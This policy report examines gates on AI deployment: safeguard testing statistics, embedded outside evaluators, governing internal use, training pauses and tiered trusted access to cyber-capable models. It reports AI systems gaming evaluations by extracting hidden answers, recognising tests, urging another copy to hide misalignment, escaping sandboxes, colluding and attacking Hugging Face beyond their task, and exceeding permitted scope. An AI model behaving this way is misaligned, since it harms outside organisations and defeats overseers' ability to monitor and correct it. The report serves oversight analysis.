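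Tests of safeguards raise a different statistical problem, because the hoped-for result is no failures at all. Suppose a classifier blocks all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

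By the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. A model with a perfect score could therefore still comply with one harmful request in a hundred. If users sent 100,000 such requests, as many as 1,000 could succeed. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

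Even that calculation assumes that the test requests resemble those real attackers will send. Attackers change their wording until something works and then share the method, so a rate measured on a fixed list of requests can be far too low. Developers therefore also need people to search for jailbreaks.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

More attempts do not help when testers cannot agree on what counts as a success. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which was better access than many testers have had.

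METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score it. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

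| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The standard method may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work.

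METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but the trend is a poor guide to models that depart from it, and those are the most important models for a gate to catch.

Testers are also running out of hard enough tasks. AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. By that measure, it had already passed the example threshold in METR's template, but the tests could not show by how much. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. As abilities become harder to measure, developers will have to fall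 back on the precautionary rule more often.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. If a model behaves better in what it takes to be a test, a pass shows only how it behaves under those conditions. A model that recognises a capability test could also do badly on purpose. The rule of three doesn't solve this problem, because 300 trials without a failure limit the failure rate only for situations that the model treats in the same way. Failures are still informative, because a model that misbehaves in a test is capable of misbehaving elsewhere.

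METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected the incidents in its own monitoring and reported them, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. But if METR is right, good behaviour in tests can no longer show that a model is safe. Testers then need other evidence, such as training records and logs of the model's use inside the company, and a conventional pre-release evaluation does not give them the deep access needed to check it.

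### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. That summer, both companies had disclosed test runs in which their models broke into other organisations' systems.

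Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, and each said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies also have other business together. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR avoids part of this conflict by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it free access and tokens.

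In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six people from METR have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio has a more limited role and needs approval to publish. METR's list of updates shows that it has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

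OpenAI's scheme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted.

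Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models. Transluce may request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo has four months, but may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

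Critics contrasted these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and the fact that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment.

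Outside evaluators learn little from access to staff who are afraid to speak. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

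Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this is the agreement's most important restriction for release decisions. It covers every model awaiting release, so the public could not learn of a problem from Transluce until the model was out. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will, however, receive the unredacted findings. If Transluce finds a serious fault in an unreleased model, the committee will have to act on it without public pressure.

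## Gates before release: training, testing and use inside the company

A model can do harm outside the company that developed it even if it is never released. The developer is the first user of any new model, and training and testing already connect the model to tools and networks. A gate at public release cannot prevent harm in the months before it.

During reinforcement learning, a model may practise by writing and running software, which it should do in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Elicitation is riskier because testers make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A developer may therefore run the most dangerous form of a model before it has assessed the danger, with only the sandbox and the company's monitoring to contain the model. Thieves can also copy the model's weights before release, as soon as the weights exist.

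Early gates did not cover the period before release. In 2023, a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability threshold, starting with GPT-4. The board did not decide whether to train such models (OpenAI, 2023).

### The argument for governing internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report notes that the internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers receive. The company can also use it for unusually valuable work, above all AI research. If AI can do the work of scarce researchers, the company with the best model can build the next one faster and increase its lead. It may then prefer to keep its best model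 to itself, possibly for as long as the model is in use, and gates that apply only at release would not cover that model.

The report concentrates on two dangers. First, a company could unknowingly use a scheming system, which covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to automate AI research or even safety research. The system could then gain access to more and more resources without anyone noticing. Second, rapid progress inside a company could give it enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before the public or government knows what it has built.

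These were scenarios, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their own models. They found no public evidence on whether companies examined internal systems less carefully than released ones. But a capable model in a badly built sandbox can also cause harm without scheming, so the case for an earlier gate doesn't depend on scheming.

Stix and colleagues want frontier safety frameworks to cover internal deployment explicitly and to require tests for scheming before internal use begins. A usage policy would specify which staff may use a model and under what conditions. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would enforce it. The company would write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would also plan with governments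 for emergencies that these controls fail to prevent.

Stix and colleagues found that risk evaluations and limits on internal access and use already apply in other industries, to dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. They also examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and concluded that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than a public or commercial release.

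A strict gate before internal use could keep out the safety researchers who need access to a model to find out what is wrong with it. Tiered access can solve this by admitting them first and everyone else later. A harder problem to fix is that the proposed oversight bodies would belong to the company, so leaders who are also responsible for revenue could overrule them, as OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

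### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went beyond the task OpenAI had set and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the Chilean newspaper La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026).

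The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. La Tercera reports that some agents ran experiments that hurt their own chances of success but helped the group.

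The behaviour resembles the cheating METR had seen in GPT-5.6 Sol, but here the victim was a real company. The agents needed only a score to improve, skill at hacking and a way out of their isolation, not a plan to harm anyone. A gate before the test could have prevented the attack if it had required OpenAI to show that its isolation worked and that its monitoring could catch a breach within hours. A release gate would not have prevented it, because OpenAI itself was running the agents.

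Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted in September that similar but less serious incidents had occurred at his company, and partly blamed its imperfect filtering of broken training environments (Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026). He also warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful misaligned agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the forecast comes from someone arguing for slower development, and the July attack did far less damage.

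### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Just over three weeks later, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

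That pause ended after 11 days, on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident that triggered the pause to 2 September, but 20 September fits its length and matches earlier reports.

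Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and the agents succeeded. They used previously unknown software flaws and OpenAI's own configuration errors to move between systems, communicate across barriers meant to isolate them and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during frontier training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected it in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but did not release a new version until OpenAI warned them.

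The pause was useful because OpenAI tested the containment that had failed and changed it before restarting. Afterwards, OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported several new vulnerabilities that they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training three weeks earlier.

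OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a released product, the evidence can come from tests of the finished model. During training the model is still changing, so the developer also has to show that its sandboxes, monitoring and shutdown procedures would contain a more capable model than the one it last tested. The safety case should state how much the model may improve before the developer has to stop and make the argument again, so that the developer can't keep using an old case for a much stronger model. An outside reviewer also needs the power to reject the case, because otherwise the developer alone decides whether its own argument is good enough.

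### Anthropic's measures of 30 November 2026

In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

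In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes what Anthropic is doing in the meantime. The company has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal the weights of its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments. Protection against theft has to come before training, because stolen weights cannot be recovered. The 18,000 fixes show that people did the work, but it is hard to tell how much safer the company is without knowing how serious the issues were.

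News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, said the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models. Lotz's Axios article, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), led with the training delay. The summary of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a release delay.

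Amodei's essay covers two separate measures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic postponed pretraining and also put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, mentions both measures and adds that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. CNN was therefore right about a pause in releases, but the six weeks apply only to training. The pause in releases was also recent, since Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

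Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, but alignment and security work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Amodei does not think AI can yet build its successors without people, but says it may be able to soon. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod that slows a nuclear reaction, because it would stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. The wait would also give researchers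 time to study a model before using it to design its successor.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. His case for waiting therefore depends on how much a limited delay can achieve.

### How much a short wait achieves

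Two weeks is very little time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a case in which self-improvement takes off and needs six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to reach a critical level. The two-week waits would then total only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop but only slows from 90 km/h to 85.

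A wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, the old model helps to complete work that would have taken w/g days with the new one. The loss from each wait is therefore

delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
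|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

This simple calculation leaves out the effect of each delay on later generations. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a fuller model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. If their model is roughly right, even the longer wait he wants the law to require would provide much less time than that. But the estimate comes from a single model of a process nobody has observed.

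Amodei concedes that 14 days is much shorter than he wants, but argues that even a short wait prevents the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model starts improving the next one at once. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes this passage and agrees that the rule could limit runaway improvement. The table gives this view some support, because a wait holds back progress more when each model is a large advance on the last, which is the case Amodei fears most. However, a 14-day wait would rule out only an extremely fast loop, since it would still allow 26 generations a year if every model had to help build the next, compared with six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day one.

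A fourteen-day wait is more useful as time for inspection. It contains ten working days, the same amount of time METR had to test Claude Opus 5.5. That may be enough to repeat familiar tests and find an obvious fault, but not to investigate new behaviour. The wait also helps only if somebody can extend it after a bad result, because otherwise capability research can begin on day 15 regardless.

The pretraining delay has a similar limit, because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during it. That research may find better training methods, which the company could use in January to recover some of the capability it gave up by waiting. Anthropic can respond that it has moved staff out of capability work, and that it now assesses whether major algorithmic advances are safe and possible to monitor before using them in training. Stopping small experiments too would hinder safety research.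 The six-week delay is therefore better understood as time to prepare for a larger model than as a halt in progress.

The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which work counts as safety research. The exemption makes that classification important, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its usefulness.

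The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, provides some outside evidence for the training delay. In it, the company had already told investors it was postponing pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could carry legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. But the prospectus cannot show whether Anthropic keeps to the 14-day rule.

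Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who he thinks can check whether a company follows the practices it claims. This is plausible at Anthropic, given the access METR's staff already have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that AI companies have given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. To check compliance with the waiting period, evaluators mainly need the date training ended and a log of what the model did over the next two weeks. Anthropic could make their job easier by having its computer systems block the new model from capability projects during the wait, so that the rule does not depend on every employee and agent remembering it.

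### Signs that an internal gate has failed

Internal use that begins before the risk assessment is the clearest sign of failure. Anthropic has started to assess risks when it trains models and uses them internally, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Even a thorough assessment can come too late, so observers should compare its date with the day staff or agents first used the model for ordinary work. Outsiders can't do this if the company publishes only the release date. A system card written before internal deployment, as Stix and colleagues propose, would provide both dates.

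Early access for safety researchers does not by itself mean the gate has failed, because their findings may be part of the assessment. The company should say who had early access and what the model could reach. If hundreds of engineers were using the model and it had access to the company's code, it was already in general internal use, even if the company called it something else.

Another warning sign is when an incident becomes public months later. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face attack, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The attack therefore appears to have been the most visible of many incidents, although some may have been minor.

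A short delay can be justified, since publishing a software flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. The company can still tell the affected organisation immediately and publish the details after the repair. Its report should give four dates: when the incident happened, when the company detected it, when it told those affected and when it told the public. A long gap between the incident and its detection means monitoring failed. If the company detected the incident long before it warned those affected, it knew of the danger and left them exposed.

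## Choosing who gets access first

Once a model has passed the internal gates, the developer has to choose its first outside users. Under trusted access, approved users get the model and everyone else gets a more restricted version or nothing. A developer that uses this approach has to decide who may apply, what to check, what each group may do, what records to keep and how to revoke access.

Who should get access first depends on the purpose of the delay before wider release. Defenders, such as the operators of a power grib or the maintainers of widely used software, are the best choice if the delay is meant to give them time to repair their systems. Independent researchers are better placed to search for faults in the model. Large customers bring revenue and a variety of real tasks, but they have the weakest claim to early access on safety grounds unless many people depend on the systems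 they run.

Trusted access is most developed in cybersecurity, where a request often looks the same whoever sends it. A server's owner and a thief may both ask a model to find a way into the server. A classifier that checks only the request must block both or allow both, so the developer needs to know who is asking.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme by December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and the company warned that some upcoming models might reach its High threshold. The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, expanded beyond its small pilot in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber. Individuals could verify themselves on a web page, while companies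 applied through OpenAI's representatives (VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*). In May, OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models still frequently refused requests from many defenders. That month OpenAI split access into two tiers under the name Daybreak, as described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Its users may develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks authorised by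 the system's owner).

The tiers remove different safeguards. Blue removed the system-level screening around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the refusals the model had learned in training. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. The company measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore made almost no difference to advanced work, but the test did not measure the routine defence that OpenAI recommends it for.

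One request was for a tool that gets around the password store on Apple computers and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A penetration tester could use such a tool to show a client how its staff's logins might be stolen, but an intruder could use it for actual theft. The safety of OpenAI's decision to provide this help therefore depends on how well it vets the person asking.

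By the end of November, permissions also depended on the model, as the help page from OpenAI set out.

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

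GPT-6 Astra is an exception, as it also refuses less for Blue users whose organisation has Red approval. For everyone else, Blue has become less valuable without anyone losing their approval. In August, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had introduced as its strongest model, but it does not do so on the newer Astra models. OpenAI has a reason for the change, since it rated Astra Critical and Sol only High. Defenders should still check which models an approval covers, because they can't tell from the tier's name.

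### Checks, records and revocation

When a company applies for Daybreak, Persona, an identity-checking service, first verifies its business. OpenAI then assesses whether the company is eligible and suitable, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains. The assessment covers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access.

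The applicant's security matters because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its permissions. From September OpenAI required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that stop a stolen password from being enough to log in. Organisations with Red must use single sign-on, which lets them control all their employees' logins centrally. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator has to enable them for particular users or projects, so an organisation can give them to its security team without giving them to its accounts department.

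Developers also need records to investigate misuse. Anthropic requires users of its equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. It makes a temporary exception for some customers with zero data retention agreements, under which it does not store their requests and answers. OpenAI keeps approval for Daybreak separate from such agreements, and projects with zero data retention generally need an additional safety-processing arrangement before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Customers have a good reason to want less retention, because a log of a security team's work can list flaws the team has not fixed yet.

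Revoking access to a hosted model is technically easy, but the developer cannot take back exploits the user has already obtained. OpenAI's onboarding guide covers removing access from a wrongly configured workspace, but neither that guide nor the help page explains how the company investigates suspected abuse, when it suspends a user or how the user can appeal. A developer should settle these rules before admitting anyone, because cutting off a large customer is harder when staff must invent the procedure during the dispute.

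### GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected Daybreak Red customers. It planned to admit all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it rated High, to every Red customer. At the end of November, GPT-6 Cyber still required separate approval.

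The new model is a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among its early users. By default, the model accepts API requests only from approved networks, so a stolen access key does not work outside those networks. OpenAI also added monitoring for cyber tasks and checks on whether the model's actions match what the user authorised. The company is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential service providers with limited resources.

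OpenAI had to guard against the model as well as its users, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked. In the company's tests, which left out the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in normal use, GPT-5.6 Cyber strayed outside its permitted scope in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits in every run, according to KV.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*.

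If the rates held in practice, 10,000 runs would produce about seven violations instead of 551, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have verified this improvement. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the company had also trained the model with a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The model may therefore behave better in tests that resemble the simulation than in unfamiliar situations. The figures also don't measure the risk from dishonest customers. A model that stays within its user's instructions will still attack the wrong target if the user lies about having permission.

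### Restricting a model or only some of its functions

On 30 September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now" because of safety concerns and released it only to a restricted group (Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). It is unclear whether Google has widened access since. "For now" is too vague to serve as a gate, because outsiders need to know what kinds of user are in the group and what result would let others in.

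With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI planned a broad release but kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group. This gives the public the model's harmless uses sooner, but it relies on classifiers to separate those uses from dangerous ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Restricting the whole model is safer until the developer can identify dangerous requests. After that, restricting only the dangerous functions lets the public use the rest of the model.

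In October, Anthropic combined its earlier verification scheme with Project Glasswing to make three tiers, introduced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the few organisations given Specialized Access, which are authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic has tested how well the tiers separate these functions.

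Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of testing Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each challenge, then repeated the test with the safeguards for different groups of users.

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
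| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

In Anthropic's own test, the tiers allowed different things. But the four complete operations under Defense Access show that the lower tier is not harmless, and the high success rate under Red Team Access makes careful vetting essential. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days, while Red Team reviews may take a few weeks. Organisations that qualify can use Defense Access while they wait for a Red Team decision.

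### Trusted access in biology

The same approach could work in biology, where general safeguards also obstruct legitimate research. According to the *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI treats these models as High in biology and chemistry as well as in cybersecurity.

A developer would have to check biology applicants differently, however, because nobody owns a virus species in the way that a security team can show it owns the server it wants to test. The developer would need evidence about the laboratory, such as its institution, its biosafety approvals and the purpose of the project. Supervision is also harder, because much of the dangerous work would happen in a laboratory, where the developer cannot monitor it. A new vaccine or treatment also usually takes much longer than a software repair, which a company can often distribute within days. These differences justify a narrower top tier in biology,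 with more reliance on institutions that already supervise laboratories.

### Who gets left out

Early access can strengthen companies that are already powerful. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may build OpenAI's models into the security products and services they sell. A small competitor without the same access has to sell a weaker product and may find it harder to pass the security checks.

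OpenAI answers that these partners use the models on behalf of their customers, whose systems they already know (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*). A hospital with no security researchers may well gain more from a competent contractor than from a model it can't operate. But direct access to the model stays with the partner (ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*), so the hospital gets protection by becoming the customer of a favoured company, and the commercial benefits are concentrated among those companies.

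Free and subsidised access is a better answer to the fairness objection. Anthropic (2026) launched regular free scans for open-source projects in October, along with a programme that sends engineers and models to defenders of power, water and transport systems. Such help can reach unpaid maintainers of essential software. The developer still chooses whom to help, so a subsidy does not make the selection impartial.

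The choice of countries is even harder to defend as neutral. A European grid operator that wants Anthropic's top tier needs the approval of an American company working with the American government. OpenAI argued that government-run access to GPT-5.6 should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept tools from "global partners". The same objection applies when a company chooses who gets access. A developer can reasonably refuse an organisation that might pass its access to a hostile state, but it should judge that risk for each organisation, because attackers can exploit a flaw in shared software in any country.

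Access limits also hinder legitimate researchers. Some told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the refusals removed, The Vanguard USA reported. The figures for advanced requests make this complaint credible. Red would solve the problem, but individuals cannot apply for it, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. Anthropic also excludes individuals from Red Team Access.

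Excluding people who don't work for an organisation has a sensible basis, because an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose if they abuse the model. But it also shuts out independent researchers with long records of reporting flaws responsibly. Developers could admit these researchers through a university or software foundation that vouches for them and supervises their accounts. This would take more work than excluding everyone without an employer, but it would assess each person's risk more directly.

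### Who should decide

Applicants know which factors OpenAI considers, but not how it weighs them or what would be enough to qualify. OpenAI has a good reason to keep its fraud checks secret, since precise criteria could teach impostors how to pass. But that doesn't justify concealing how many people apply, how many are accepted, which sectors and countries they come from, or whether anyone can appeal.

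In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose taking more of the decision away from developers. Their model would give broad access to AI for learning, require registration for research systems as their abilities increase, and make access to frontier systems vetted and traceable. Each system would be placed in the highest tier indicated by its capability, autonomy, field of use or intended purpose. They accept that developers can assign tiers quickly, but object that nobody independent verifies the result. They consider laws authoritative but slow and coarse, so they recommend independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes.

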